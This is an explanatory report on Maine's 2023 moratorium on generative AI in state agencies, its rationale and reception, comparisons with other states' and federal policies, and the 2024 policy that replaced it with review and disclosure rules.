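# Maine's 2023 Moratorium on Generative AI in State Agencies

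## What the June 2023 directive prohibited and why

On 21 June 2023 the State of Maine barred its executive-branch agencies from using generative AI for at least six months. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. The best-known example at the time was OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Maine's Office of Information Technology (MaineIT) imposed the ban, which it called a moratorium, through a two-page order, *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023). MaineIT later extended the moratorium to the end of March 2024, and in July 2024 replaced it with a standing policy on generative AI.

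MaineIT runs the computers, networks and software of the executive branch, the part of state government that answers to the governor. According to MaineIT's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it serves about 11,000 employees in 15 cabinet-level departments and various boards, commissions and smaller agencies. Its authority comes from a state statute, the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 5, Chapter 163. Office of Information Technology* (2025), which gives the Chief Information Officer (CIO), the state's top technology official, the power to set policies and standards for the use of information technology, including privacy and security. State agencies also need the CIO's approval to acquire or use data-processing services, and since 2005 the Legislature has defined data processing to include "all word or text manipulation processing". Although that definition wasn't written with chatbots in mind,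 it covers a program that drafts memos, so MaineIT needed no new law to act.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free website, so state employees could use it without buying or installing anything. By June 2023, the hype had been "unmissable for months", according to StateScoop's report on the order, *Maine taps brakes on ChatGPT use*. A MaineIT spokesperson did not tell StateScoop whether any Maine agency had begun trying such tools, so it is unclear how much work the order interrupted.

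### The terms of the order

Acting CIO Nicholas Marquis announced the ban in an email to all executive-branch agencies and employees, according to *Maine Bans Artificial Intelligence Use by State Agencies for 6 Months*, a same-day report for the news site The Maine Wire (Tomic, 2023). The ban took effect immediately and covered every unit of the executive branch that uses the state network, including committees and boards.

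MaineIT prohibited the "adoption or use" of generative AI for any State of Maine business, wherever the work happened, so an employee could not draft a work memo with ChatGPT on a laptop at home. The ban also covered any use on a device connected to the state network, including personal uses such as making a birthday card with an image generator. The word "adoption" presumably meant that an agency could not take on a new product either, even if nobody had used it yet. Employees could still use generative AI for personal purposes on their own devices off the state network, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe on a personal phone at home.

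MaineIT named large language models "like ChatGPT", which generate text, and software that generates images, music, computer code, simulated voices and art. The heading above this list links to a Word document on the state's internal site whose file name suggests a fuller list, but the public got no such list. When the cybersecurity columnist Dan Lohrmann asked about one for *Maine CISO on the State’s Six-Month Generative AI ‘Pause’* (2023), Nathan Willigar, the state's Chief Information Security Officer (CISO), answered only that the directive was "broad in nature".

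The ban exempted chatbots that MaineIT had already approved. The exemption makes some sense because government chatbots are older than ChatGPT, and many of the early ones did not generate text in the same way. Connecticut, for example, launched one called Robin in 2019, but may soon rebuild it to use large language models, according to StateTech (2026), a trade magazine. If a chatbot on Maine's approved list had been rebuilt this way in the autumn of 2023, the exemption for "currently approved" technology would have left unclear whether the new version was still allowed.

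An agency that wanted an exception had to request a waiver through its account manager, the MaineIT employee who works with that agency. MaineIT did not set criteria for granting waivers. It promised to review the directive in six months, around 21 December 2023, and to revise it "as necessary", but it set no expiry date for the ban.

The directive also did not name a penalty. Under Chapter 163, an agency that fails to follow the CIO's data-processing standards may not buy computer equipment, software or services until it complies. A lawyer would have to determine whether a cybersecurity directive counts as such a standard, but the penalty would apply to the agency, not to individual employees.

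The order did not bind the Legislature, the courts, local governments or the public. It also excluded agencies that the Legislature has created outside the executive branch, which are termed semiautonomous in chapter 163. Its wording is less clear for the courts, the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the State Auditor and the State Treasurer. MaineIT's *Annual Report* (2024) lists all of them among the offices that receive its network support, and the phrase "any device connected to the State of Maine network", read alone, would include a court clerk's computer. But the order was addressed only to executive-branch agencies, which probably better indicates whom MaineIT meant to bind. MaineIT's later *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* clarified the point by expressly covering other branches' systems if they rely on the state's wide area network.

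### What counted as generative AI

MaineIT took its definition of generative AI from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Gartner describes it as AI that learns from data and then produces "brand-new, unique artifacts that resemble but do not repeat the original data". A text generator learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of writing, then builds an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment. Nobody has written or checked the answer beforehand, the same question can produce different answers, and a fluent sentence can be false.

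However, in the sentence that imposes the ban, MaineIT explained the term differently, adding in parentheses "i.e., produces uncontrolled results". That explanation is about whether anyone controls the output, while Gartner's definition is about whether the output is new. A month later, Willigar gave Lohrmann a third version, describing the target as AI "that produces unstructured responses to unstructured input". Unstructured input would include a question typed in the user's own words, as opposed to a form with boxes to tick. Willigar said that other AI the state already used follows structured inputs and logic, while generative AI "develops its own logic".

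The three versions agree on many products. ChatGPT meets all of them. A chatbot on a Texas state website meets none, at least as StateScoop (2024) described it. Users can type anything, but the bot answers from the site's list of frequently asked questions, which officials control, and hands anything else to a live person.

Indiana's chatbot is harder to classify. It searches only the state's public web pages and summarizes the results with a large language model, according to *IN Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers. Each summary is new text, so the chatbot meets Gartner's definition. Limiting the sources does not fix a summary's wording, and a summary can misstate a correct page, although Indiana could fairly argue that using only official pages and filtering the content keeps the results controlled. Maine would probably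 have had to treat a new chatbot of this design as banned, because MaineIT had explicitly named large language models.

The order also left unclear whether it covered email programs that offer to finish a sentence. These programs produce text in response to free typing, which on a literal reading is enough to meet Willigar's test and arguably Gartner's. Yet few people would call a three-word suggestion that the writer can ignore an uncontrolled result. Features like this also tend to be added to software that an employer approved long ago, and the exemption covered only chatbots. If a supplier added a writing assistant to an agency's approved word processor in August 2023, the agency could not have learned from the order whether to switch it off. MaineIT's later policy calls such features "embedded GenAI" and sets a rule for them, but the 2023 order did not mention them.

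### The reasons, and whether a ban answers them

MaineIT justified the moratorium by citing risks related to security, privacy, algorithmic bias, trustworthiness, opaque design, malware, misinformation, and phishing. These risks fall into three groups: state or personal data could leave the state's control, the software could give biased or unreliable output that nobody could explain, and attackers could use it against the state.

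The most concrete worry was about data, since MaineIT warned that these systems often collect or share business and personal data, sometimes unintentionally. If a caseworker pastes a benefits file into a public chatbot to get a summary, the file goes to a private company's servers, and the company may use it to train later versions of the product. A ban on staff use prevents this only if employees comply, and the order contained no instruction to block the websites. The ban was also broader than this worry required, because a rule against entering confidential information would have prevented the same leak while allowing other uses. The order did not mention contractors, many of whom handle state data on their own networks, though the phrase "all State of Maine business" might cover them.

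Bias and unreliability are also problems that a ban on use can prevent. If no agency uses the software, its invented facts cannot end up in letters to residents, and its slanted summaries cannot affect decisions on claims. But part of MaineIT's argument applied to more than generative AI. It wrote of the difficulty of keeping "adequate understanding and control over AI-based decisions", including their fairness. Software that scores or sorts people, for example by flagging tax returns for audit, raises that concern at least as much as a chatbot does, but the moratorium did not cover such software unless it was generative.

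The threat from attackers is the one reason given for the moratorium that does not support it well. MaineIT pointed to the ability of generative AI to produce "credible-seeming misinformation", spread malware and carry out sophisticated phishing, which means tricking people with fake messages into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Willigar gave Lohrmann a similar answer, citing threat analysts' expectation that criminals would use the technology to impersonate people. These concerns may be right, but the directive does not bind criminals, who can use generative AI against state employees whether or not those employees use it themselves.

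Attacks on the state continued. In 2024, attackers got into state systems through phishing, manipulated search results and compromised websites, according to MaineIT's annual report for that year. MaineIT also reported that a phishing campaign in 2025 took over one state account and used it to spread further. It did not attribute either set of attacks to AI, so they are not evidence about generative AI, but they do show that the danger comes from outside. Defences against it include staff training and stronger sign-in methods, which MaineIT was working on separately. In 2023 it was already sending test phishing messages to most agencies every month, according to its *Office of Information Technology Annual Report* for that year.

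A narrower version of the argument does support a ban. An employee might run computer code from a chatbot without noticing a security hole in it, or install a malicious program that poses as an AI tool. Keeping staff away from all generative AI tools reduces both risks. But it also prevents the state's own cybersecurity staff from using the technology unless they get a waiver. That is a real drawback, because the state security chiefs whom Deloitte (2026) surveyed see AI as both an emerging threat and a powerful tool for cyber defence.

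Beyond the specific risks, MaineIT was concerned that it did not yet understand the technology. It wrote that the "complete risk" of the technology "remains unknown", and in the email that Tomic quoted, Marquis told staff that the risks were "both known and unknowable". Willigar added that fast-moving vendors were putting growing pressure on state and local governments to adopt these products. A pause addresses uncertainty about the risks if someone uses the time to study them.

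MaineIT planned to start from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. It lists qualities of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, security, transparency, privacy and the management of harmful bias, and gives organizations a way to identify, measure and manage the risks of using a particular system for a particular purpose. It does not classify products as safe or unsafe, so MaineIT would have to make those judgements itself, which it had not done as of June 2023.

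### The TikTok directive

MaineIT had already used the same type of directive in January 2023, when *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-01* (2023) banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. The AI directive reuses some sentences from the TikTok ban almost word for word, including the opening about "a rapidly evolving cyber threat landscape". Both directives went to the same agencies and allowed waivers.

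The case for the TikTok ban was much more specific. MaineIT cited "well-documented national security risks" and a federal law that had just barred the app from federal government devices. It could cite no federal ban on generative AI, only the NIST guidance. By its own account, MaineIT banned TikTok as a result of assessing risky products, whereas it banned generative AI so that it could assess the technology.

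The TikTok directive was also the stricter and clearer of the two. It barred agencies from signing new contracts for the app or with any company that used it to handle state data. Staff had to delete it from state phones and from personal phones connected to state systems. Anyone who ignored the directive risked discipline "up to and including termination". The directive was clearer largely because TikTok is one app with one owner and employees can see whether it is on a phone, whereas many products use generative AI, some without advertising it.

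In the week of the AI order, the Legislature also voted unanimously to ban TikTok from state government devices, as Palanza reported in *Legislature Unanimously Approves TikTok Ban on Government-Issued Devices* (2023). MaineIT alone decided on the generative AI moratorium. A later cybersecurity law required a list of banned suppliers, and MaineIT's *Prohibited Technologies* (2024) now includes both TikTok and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of generative AI. That list applies to the Legislature, the courts and local governments as well as to state agencies.

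## How the ban was received and what other states did

Brandon Pugh, who led cybersecurity work at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed with MaineIT that generative AI raised privacy and security problems. But he doubted that a ban would do much to solve them. "I would question how much is going to be different in six months," he told StateScoop shortly after the order. He also thought Maine had plenty to draw on. Generative AI was older than ChatGPT, the NIST framework already existed, and NIST launched a working group on the newest tools in the same week as Maine's order. Pugh preferred to let employees use the software to get more done, with safeguards such as a rule against sharing residents' private information.

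The NIST framework helps Pugh's case less than it seems to, because MaineIT had cited it in the directive. Both sides accepted the framework but disagreed about whether employees could use the software while the state applied the guidance. Applying it takes time, but one employee can do that while another uses ChatGPT to tidy up a meeting agenda. California did something similar. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to report on uses, risks and policies by early November 2023, according to Route Fifty's *States wrestle with AI-driven future* (2023), and the state's CIO said agencies were already experimenting with AI products.

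Willigar defended the ban at more length a month later, when Lohrmann asked why Maine had not just limited the use of AI with policies, as other states had. Willigar answered that every state has "its own unique approach to managing its cyber risk profile" and that Maine wanted to assess the risks to its own systems first. The first half of that answer would justify any policy. Willigar's better argument was that some risks were still unknown. Unlike a rule such as Pugh's, a ban also guards against dangers its writers have not thought of.

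It is less clear how Maine expected to discover those dangers. When Lohrmann asked what the state was doing to test the technology, Willigar described reviewing federal guidance and best practices as they appeared, but mentioned no trials. MaineIT also told StateScoop that it would refine its view of what to allow "as federal and state regulatory frameworks emerge". The answer to Pugh's question, then, was that other people would have published more guidance by December, though Maine had no control over when they did. Willigar acknowledged that the review might take longer than six months, and it did.

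Lohrmann, who published the interview in Government Technology, took a middle position. The columnist was torn at first, fearing that Maine would seem to be limiting creativity and new technology, but applauded the "bold and decisive" move to protect networks and data while the state wrote its rules. Lohrmann was already well disposed toward Maine's security team, having praised it in earlier columns. Lohrmann reported that other people's reactions on LinkedIn were "all over the map".

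### Whether Maine was first

Lohrmann called the ban the first by any state "that I'm aware of", and Tomic wrote that Maine "may be" the first. No earlier statewide ban is publicly known, but a state could have sent one to its staff without telling the press.

Maine was not the first state to write rules on generative AI. Kansas had issued a policy on 19 May 2023, a month earlier, and the National Governors Association's *State Resource List on AI* (2024) dates a New Hampshire code of ethics for generative AI to 20 June, the day before Maine's order.

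In early May, before Maine's moratorium, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told employees it was blocking ChatGPT and similar sites, according to Federal News Network. The agency called this an "interim decision" and gave reasons similar to Maine's. It said that releasing information to AI tools could lead to data breaches, identity theft, fraud or the accidental release of privileged material. Unlike the EPA, which blocked the sites, MaineIT told employees not to use them.

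The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the federal government, offers an even closer comparison. On 9 June, twelve days before Maine acted, its CIO issued a letter blocking public chatbots from the agency's network and devices. Employees could apply to use the tools for research relevant to their jobs, or for non-sensitive work with information already in the public domain. Maine also offered waivers but didn't say what would qualify for one, so an analyst who wanted to summarize a published report would have had a much better idea of the chances of approval at the GSA than in Maine.

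FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT* reported that by early 2024 the Department of Energy, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Agriculture had also blocked or banned ChatGPT on their systems. The Department of Energy made its block temporary, allowed exceptions for particular business needs, and gave employees a sandbox, a closed environment where they could try the technology safely. This is probably the best model for a pause, because staff learned about the tools first-hand while the block protected the rest of the department's data.

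### Bans and rules in 2023 and 2024

Maine's ban looks more unusual when compared with other states' policies. Government Technology described Maine's approach as "wait and see" at a time when many states were forming task forces and research groups. Kansas and Maryland went further and let their employees use generative AI tools under written rules. The table compares their policies with those of Maine and the EPA.

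| | Default for staff | Data staff may enter | Who approves | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, May 2023 | Barred; sites blocked | None | No exceptions reported | No rule reported |
| Maine, June 2023 | Barred | None without a waiver | MaineIT, by waiver | No rule |
| Kansas, July 2023 | Allowed | Only material fit for public release, and nothing copyrighted | No sign-off for ordinary use | Required for computer code and for contractors |
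| Maryland, May 2024 | Allowed for reputable commercial tools | Nothing confidential or about individuals | No sign-off for ordinary use; the state technology department reviews purchases | Depends on the audience and on how much the AI wrote |

Willigar wanted Maine to pause partly because the industry was moving so fast, but Jeff Maxon, then the interim chief information technology officer of Kansas, thought the speed was a reason to write rules at once. "It's out, we can't ignore it," Maxon said in StateScoop's *Kansas’ generative AI policy sets flexible guardrails*. He estimated that the state had already changed its policy three times. Governor Laura Kelly announced the policy on 17 August 2023, according to the Kansas Governor's Office's *Kelly Administration Implements Forward-Thinking Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), about two weeks after the revised text took effect.

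The State of Kansas' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) let employees use generative AI for research, drafting, summaries, proofreading and code. They could also use it in making business decisions, as long as they did not rely on it alone. A knowledgeable person had to check every answer before anyone acted on it or sent it out. A demonstration for a state legislator showed why this was necessary, when Maxon asked a chatbot for the best barbecue in Topeka and it recommended a restaurant that had been closed for six years. The next day it gave three suggestions, including the closed restaurant.

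Kansas also covered contractors, whom Maine's directive did not mention. Contractors had to disclose in their contracts any use of generative AI and could not put the state's confidential data into it without approval from the agency head, who had to consult the CISO.

Some of the Kansas rules look hasty. Staff could not use an AI's answer "verbatim", which makes sense for a letter to a resident but less sense for software. According to Maxon, the main users so far were developers, who found the tools helpful for updating old programs in COBOL, a language few programmers still know. Read literally, the rule would have required a developer to change a correct line of code before using it. Writing rules quickly leads to problems like this, though they seem minor if the state keeps revising the rules.

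Maryland acted later. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Interim Guidance for the Responsible Use of Commercial Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, dated 9 May 2024, credits guidelines from New Jersey, Vermont and Washington State. Employees could use products such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, free or paid, but not for sensitive decisions about people's benefits, hiring or legal cases.

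Maryland's data rules were stricter than Pugh's suggestion. Employees could not enter any information about individuals, even with names removed, and could upload only documents that were already public. They also had to sign up with a state email address and choose settings that prevented their input from being used to train future models.

Maryland left one large risk with its employees. The state had no agreements with the companies behind common tools, so anyone who clicked "accept" was responsible for complying with the terms and conditions. The department planned to open a formal process for reviewing tools later in 2024. Maryland therefore allowed use before building an approval process, the reverse of Maine's order.

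Maryland's disclosure rules, adapted from Vermont's, were the most detailed of the four. An employee could have an AI tool proofread a press release without disclosing it. The tool could write up to a quarter of the release, but no more, if a notice named the tool and confirmed that a person had checked the content. For an ordinary email, AI could write more than three-quarters of the text if a person edited the result and disclosed the help. Stricter limits for press releases are sensible, since a mistake in one reaches more people than a mistake in an email. The percentages are harder to defend, because after a few rounds of rewriting nobody can say whether a memo is 25% or 50% machine-written. The department more or less conceded this by telling staff to disclose if in doubt.

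Rules like these depend on thousands of employees judging correctly what is private. A ban spares them that judgement, which is an advantage over Pugh's approach, but only if they obey it. By 2024 there was some reason to doubt that they would. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) interviewed 11 state CIOs for *Generating Opportunity* (2024). StateScoop reported from the findings that some states prohibited generative AI tools, and that some CIOs said they knew employees were using them on personal devices anyway. An employee who does this in secret may well put the state's data at greater risk than one who follows Maryland's rules, because nobody has told that employee which settings to change or what to leave out.

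How common this was in Maine is unknown. None of the four governments appears to have published figures on leaks avoided or working hours lost, so we can't tell from comparing them whether bans or rules worked better.

### Where states stood in 2025 and 2026

Most states ended up closer to Kansas than to Maine's original order. In NASCIO's 2024 survey, 72% of states reported putting statewide AI policies and procedures in place, according to a NASCIO presentation. Smart Cities Dive reported that the share of state CIOs who said their employees used generative AI in daily work rose from 53% in 2024 to 82% in 2025. These figures count CIOs, so a state where a few dozen employees use a chatbot could count the same as one where everyone does. NASCIO thought the 2024 figure was implausibly low, so some of the increase may come from CIOs acknowledging use that was already going on.

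Nine in ten states were running pilot projects in 2025, but only a quarter of state CIOs had dedicated funding for AI. One CIO told NASCIO about "surprising push back" from people who did not want to use AI.

By 2026, states commonly allowed employees to use generative AI, and North Carolina's statewide policy is one example. Employees may use public tools to draft documents, summarize reports, brainstorm and write code, according to *New State Policy Sets Clear, Secure Standards for Employee Use*, an announcement from the state's technology department, NCDIT. They must register with a state email address, work in a browser or cloud environment on a state device, and avoid any product on the state's list of high-risk applications. Much of this resembles Maryland's guidance from two years earlier.

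Kansas changed its policy more, replacing it on 19 May 2026, three years to the day after adopting it, with Kansas ITEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Employees may now enter even confidential data if, among other conditions, the supplier does not keep the data or train on it, the agency can delete it, and the agency has access to logs of what people typed. Instead of protecting data by telling employees what not to type, as it did in 2023, Kansas now relies much more on restricting what the software does with the data afterwards. Agencies can write these restrictions into contracts and use the logs to partly check compliance.

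The new policy also drops the ban on verbatim use and has a simpler disclosure rule than Maryland's. Agencies must label AI-generated answers they give to the public, but they don't have to publicly disclose purely internal use. Kansas also added rules for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Its 2023 policy had not mentioned them. An agent must work within a defined scope of authority, and agencies must be able to switch it off.

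Vermont built an in-house assistant, ChatVT, which more than 700 state employees were actively using by December 2025, according to the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The agency put the cost at around $1 per user and offered the tool to every employee and contractor. But only 15% of the workforce had ever tried it, so making generative AI available does not mean that most employees will use it.

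In February 2026 Massachusetts announced the largest of these projects, a ChatGPT-based assistant for the nearly 40,000 employees of its executive branch. Vermont was already offering its own assistant to all staff, so news reports that called Massachusetts the first state to do this are right only about ChatGPT. Government Technology reported that Massachusetts chose OpenAI through competitive bidding and started with its technology office before extending access to other agencies. Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, told CBS News that the assistant does "a slice of the job", such as writing notes, and does not replace the whole job. Some state workers were wary, according to *Massachusetts becomes first state to use ChatGPT in the executive branch* (2026), a Boston.com report.

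The privacy concern in Massachusetts is similar to the one Maine had in 2023. To be much use to a child-welfare caseworker or a clerk at the motor vehicle registry, an assistant needs the personal records they work with. CommonWealth Beacon's *What it means that a state AI assistant will handle your data* pointed out that these could include tax records and medical histories. Pugh's compromise of keeping private information out of the tools would therefore rule out some of the most valuable uses.

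Massachusetts says that its assistant runs in a "walled-off environment" and that employees' prompts do not train public models, which addresses the leak Maine feared most. But ChatGPT's memory feature may still retain specific pieces of information from earlier use, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*. The state also logs basic activity for security and audits, and says it reviews those logs only through proper legal and administrative processes.

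In October 2026, after a series of AI hacking incidents, Smith (2026) reported in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* that officials still considered residents' data safe and that privacy advocates remained concerned. Massachusetts lawmakers were weighing new bills on data privacy and AI at the time.

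## From the extended ban to rules for staff

When the moratorium's six-month review came due in December 2023, MaineIT extended the ban to 31 March 2024 through a second order, Cybersecurity Directive 2024-01. The extension was meant to allow time for a risk assessment and for agencies to propose uses of generative AI.

StateScoop had already reported in June 2023 that the pause would allow for a "holistic risk assessment", so the extension suggests that six months had not been enough. Asking agencies for proposals seems to have been new, since in 2023 an agency with a use in mind could only apply for a waiver. Proposals would have helped the assessment, because the NIST framework is applied to a particular system used for a particular purpose. The same chatbot carries much less risk when it rewrites trail signs for a state park than when it summarizes medical files. No list of the proposals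 is public, so it is unclear how many agencies responded or what they wanted.

The extension came in 2024, after the promised review date. The ban stayed in force in the meantime because MaineIT had not set an expiry date in the original order.

### What the review covered

Little about the review is public. In its annual report for 2023, MaineIT wrote that the risk assessment was under way and that a task force would develop rules for adopting AI responsibly, including a framework, policy oversight and risk management practices. It did not name the task force's members or set a deadline.

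The same report suggests that the delay was partly because MaineIT was only beginning to build a team that could assess risks of any kind. It had just hired its first risk management officer for information security and an outside security company to help that officer plan, and it expected to need more resources before the work was fully running. MaineIT did not connect the hire to AI, but such a small team would probably have struggled to assess a new technology in six months.

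The fullest account of the review comes from the Maine AI Task Force, a separate group that Governor Janet Mills created in December 2024 to study AI across the state. It had 21 members and made 34 recommendations, according to the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Task Force Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence in Maine*. In an October 2025 draft of its report, the Maine AI Task Force (2025) wrote that MaineIT officials had assessed security and privacy threats, examined possible bias and ethical issues, and surveyed a "patchwork" of federal guidance and regulations. Most of these topics were already in the June 2023 directive. The draft does not describe what the officials found or mention any product trials.

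MaineIT does not appear to have published the assessment, so the best evidence of its results is the policy that followed. In the current text of the GenAI Policy, MaineIT describes the risks as "just beginning to be understood", much as it said in 2023 that the complete risk "remains unknown". The review did not settle that question, but it may have led MaineIT to consider more kinds of risk, since the policy raises concerns about intellectual property, the state's workforce and human rights, which were not among the main risks MaineIT cited in 2023. MaineIT also writes in the policy that generative AI has "significant potential" to make government more efficient.

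In its annual report for 2024, MaineIT also mentioned a Harvard Fellow who was to explore advanced AI capabilities and help plan how the state could adopt them. MaineIT did not say whether the fellow arrived in time to work on the policy.

### The gap between the ban and the policy

The extension ended on 31 March 2024. MaineIT issued the GenAI Policy 110 days later, on 19 July 2024, which was 394 days after the ban began. According to its first directive, the policy "supersedes" the moratorium, although the moratorium had already expired under the terms of the extension.

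The Maine AI Task Force's draft report gives a different chronology, stating that the review had led to guiding principles and an acceptable use policy "by early 2024". The draft's only citation for this is the GenAI Policy itself, which dates from July, so the drafters were probably just imprecise about the date. But they were well placed to know it, since MaineIT helped staff the Task Force and Nicholas Marquis, the state's CIO, sat on its technical advisory committee.

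MaineIT may have given staff an earlier document. The GenAI Policy refers employees to an internal page called "Generative AI Tools and Acceptable Use", which the public cannot open, and a version of that page could have existed before July. But MaineIT's annual report for 2024 describes the GenAI Policy without mentioning interim rules, and none are publicly known.

If there were none, an employee who wanted to use ChatGPT in May 2024 could read the situation in two ways. Either the ban had ended when the extension ran out, or it was still in force because the original directive had no expiry date and MaineIT had not withdrawn it. The second reading fits better with MaineIT's decision to supersede the moratorium in July. But an employee who had seen only the 2024 directive could reasonably have chosen the first, and punishing them for it would have been unfair.

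The gap mattered less for purchases because agencies still needed the CIO's approval under Chapter 163 to acquire data-processing services, regardless of the ban's status. The doubt was mostly about free websites that staff could open in a browser.

### The six principles

The GenAI Policy did not simply open the door to these tools. Staff may use only the tools and uses that MaineIT has approved, and they must follow six principles when they do. Generative AI should be:

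- valid and reliable
- safe, secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

MaineIT credits "a variety of sources" for the principles, including the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and the headings follow NIST's list of seven qualities of trustworthy AI almost word for word. But Maine combines safety with security and resilience, which NIST treats separately. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, while Maine's combined principle is mostly about protecting the state's data from loss, tampering and unauthorized access. A chatbot that gave a resident dangerous advice about a gas leak would be unsafe by NIST's definition but could still meet most of Maine's principle, since no data would have been exposed.

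The policy requires all personnel to adhere to the principles, but an ordinary employee cannot follow two of them. One calls for tracing a tool's output to particular parts of its training data when necessary, and the other calls for continuous scrutiny of the tool for bias. For most commercial chatbots, even the state's technical staff cannot trace output this way, because the suppliers do not release the training data. The principles make more sense as a checklist for MaineIT when it decides which tools to approve.

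The principles are also in tension with the directives that follow them. Under the first principle, a tool's outputs should be trustworthy enough to be "confidently relied upon", but the directives require staff never to assume that an output is truthful, accurate, credible or trustworthy. MaineIT can defend having both, since an employer might choose the most reliable tool available and still tell people to check its work. For an employee, though, the directive is the one to follow.

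### Using and checking AI output

The directives are much more practical than the principles. Staff may not use AI output without reviewing it, treat it as their only source, or use it to impersonate a person or an organization. Agencies may not issue policies, regulations or legislation that consist entirely of AI output.

If an analyst asks an approved chatbot how many weeks of unemployment benefits each New England state pays, they cannot put the answer straight into a briefing, because the chatbot would be the sole source. They have to look up each state's rules, so the chatbot saves very little time. If the analyst instead asks it to shorten a public report they have already read, checking the result takes a few minutes. The rules therefore make chatbots more useful for tasks where the employee already has the source material, which are also the tasks where an invented fact is easiest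 to catch.

The rule that AI output must never "be used to arrive at a final decision" is harder to interpret. MaineIT probably meant that the software must not make the decision itself, since the policy also requires a person to vet any output before anyone acts on it. Read literally, though, the rule would stop a manager from choosing between two office leases after reading an AI summary of the published terms. Kansas's 2023 rule against relying on AI alone was clearer.

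MaineIT tests employees with fake phishing messages, and realistic ones often pretend to come from a bank or a supplier. Read literally, the ban on impersonation would also prevent MaineIT from using generative AI to write such messages, even though real attackers can use it to write theirs.

MaineIT calls its main safeguard a "human in the loop", meaning a person reviews the output before the agency releases it or acts on it. The reviewer must consider accuracy, appropriateness, privacy and security. MaineIT also requires the reviewer's standing in the organization to be "commensurate with the significance/impact" of the content. For example, a clerk could approve the summary of a routine meeting, but a notice about contaminated drinking water would need someone much more senior.

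Matching a reviewer's rank to the stakes ensures that someone with authority is answerable for a serious mistake, but it is less effective at catching the mistake. A commissioner may know less about the limits for arsenic in drinking water than a staff chemist does. The policy calls for an "appropriate" reviewer, which could be read to include expertise, but it explicitly requires subject knowledge only for output produced in batches. It also doesn't require training for reviewers, though its opening statement recommends programs to build employees' skills.

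An agency expert must check a batch of output through "appropriate statistical sampling techniques". Suppose an agency uses AI to summarize 2,000 public comments on a fishing rule, and the expert finds no errors in a random sample of 100 summaries. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or around 60 bad summaries in the full set. Whether this is acceptable depends on the job. A few garbled summaries will probably not change an agency's view of what the public thinks, but 60 wrong letters about benefits would hurt 60 households. The expert has to make that judgement because MaineIT sets no sample size or maximum error rate.

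Sampling is also hard to reconcile with the rule that staff must review everything. In this example, nobody has checked 1,900 of the summaries. MaineIT presumably counts a review of the sample as a review of the batch, since it would otherwise have no reason to allow sampling.

Unlike the 2023 directive, the GenAI Policy specifies penalties. An employee who breaks the rules may face progressive discipline, "up to and including dismissal". Such discipline normally starts with something like a warning. A contractor may lose access to the state's systems, and the state will notify the contractor's employer.

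Enforcing this could be difficult because the policy does not require reviewers to record their checks, and staff must turn off a tool's usage history where they can. Turning off the history is meant to protect privacy, but it also removes evidence of what an employee asked and what the tool answered. A supervisor who suspects that a report went out unchecked may have little evidence besides the report itself and the employee's word. Logs like those Kansas has required for confidential data since 2026 would help.

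### From required to optional disclosure

An appendix to the 2024 version of the policy had a disclosure table that set limits according to how much of a text AI had written and where the text would appear. For example, if AI had written about 200 words of a 400-word beach closure notice, the agency could not issue it as a press release. With a citation to the AI tool, the agency could post the notice on a public web page or send it in an email.

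This has some logic, because newspapers and broadcasters may repeat a press release before anyone notices an error, while an agency can correct its own web page in minutes. But agencies usually post their press releases on their websites, so the same text could have been allowed or forbidden depending on whether the agency called it a press release. Maine's table also had the same weakness as Maryland's percentages from two months earlier.

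MaineIT dropped the table in what appears to be the policy's latest revision, on 28 February 2025. Disclosure is now only "recommended, at the discretion of the agency" for any external document that includes AI output. An agency that discloses can use a footnote, a header or something similar. The beach notice could now go out as a press release with no mention of AI if a suitable person had reviewed it. Even a press release written wholly by AI might be allowed, because the ban on official statements made up entirely of AI output lists only policy, legislation and regulations.

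The revision also removed a reference to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document that the Biden White House published in 2022. MaineIT gave no reason in the revised policy for either change. President Trump had taken office less than six weeks earlier, so MaineIT may have removed the reference because the document no longer reflected federal policy, or because the link had stopped working. The six principles, which draw much more on NIST than on the Blueprint, remained. One of the Blueprint's main ideas was that people should know when an automated system is being used in matters that affect them, but the new disclosure rule does not guarantee that Maine residents will know this.

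Optional disclosure is defensible for routine writing. Residents mostly need a beach notice to be correct, and the agency is responsible for it whoever wrote the first draft. A label might also make people distrust a notice that an employee has checked carefully. But disclosure was one of the few ways people outside an agency could learn that it had used AI, and little in the policy replaces it. Contractors, however, must still disclose to the state any generative AI they use to create software or other technology for it.

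The change also went against other policy in Maine. Ten weeks before the revision, Governor Mills had asked the new Task Force to look at ways to protect residents from harmful uses of AI, such as "mandating disclosure," according to the Maine AI Task Force. In June 2025 she signed LD 1727, which bars companies from using an AI chatbot without proper disclosure. State agencies, however, can decide for themselves whether to tell residents that AI wrote part of a public notice. The two rules don't strictly conflict, because a chatbot that a customer could mistake for a person is a stronger case for disclosure than a press release.

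## How Maine assesses and approves AI tools

MaineIT decides which AI tools state employees can use. Under the GenAI Policy, an agency that wants a new tool, or a new use for an approved one, emails a request to MaineIT's enterprise architects. The Architecture and Policy team vets the product, as it does any technology new to the state, and the CISO determines the risk.

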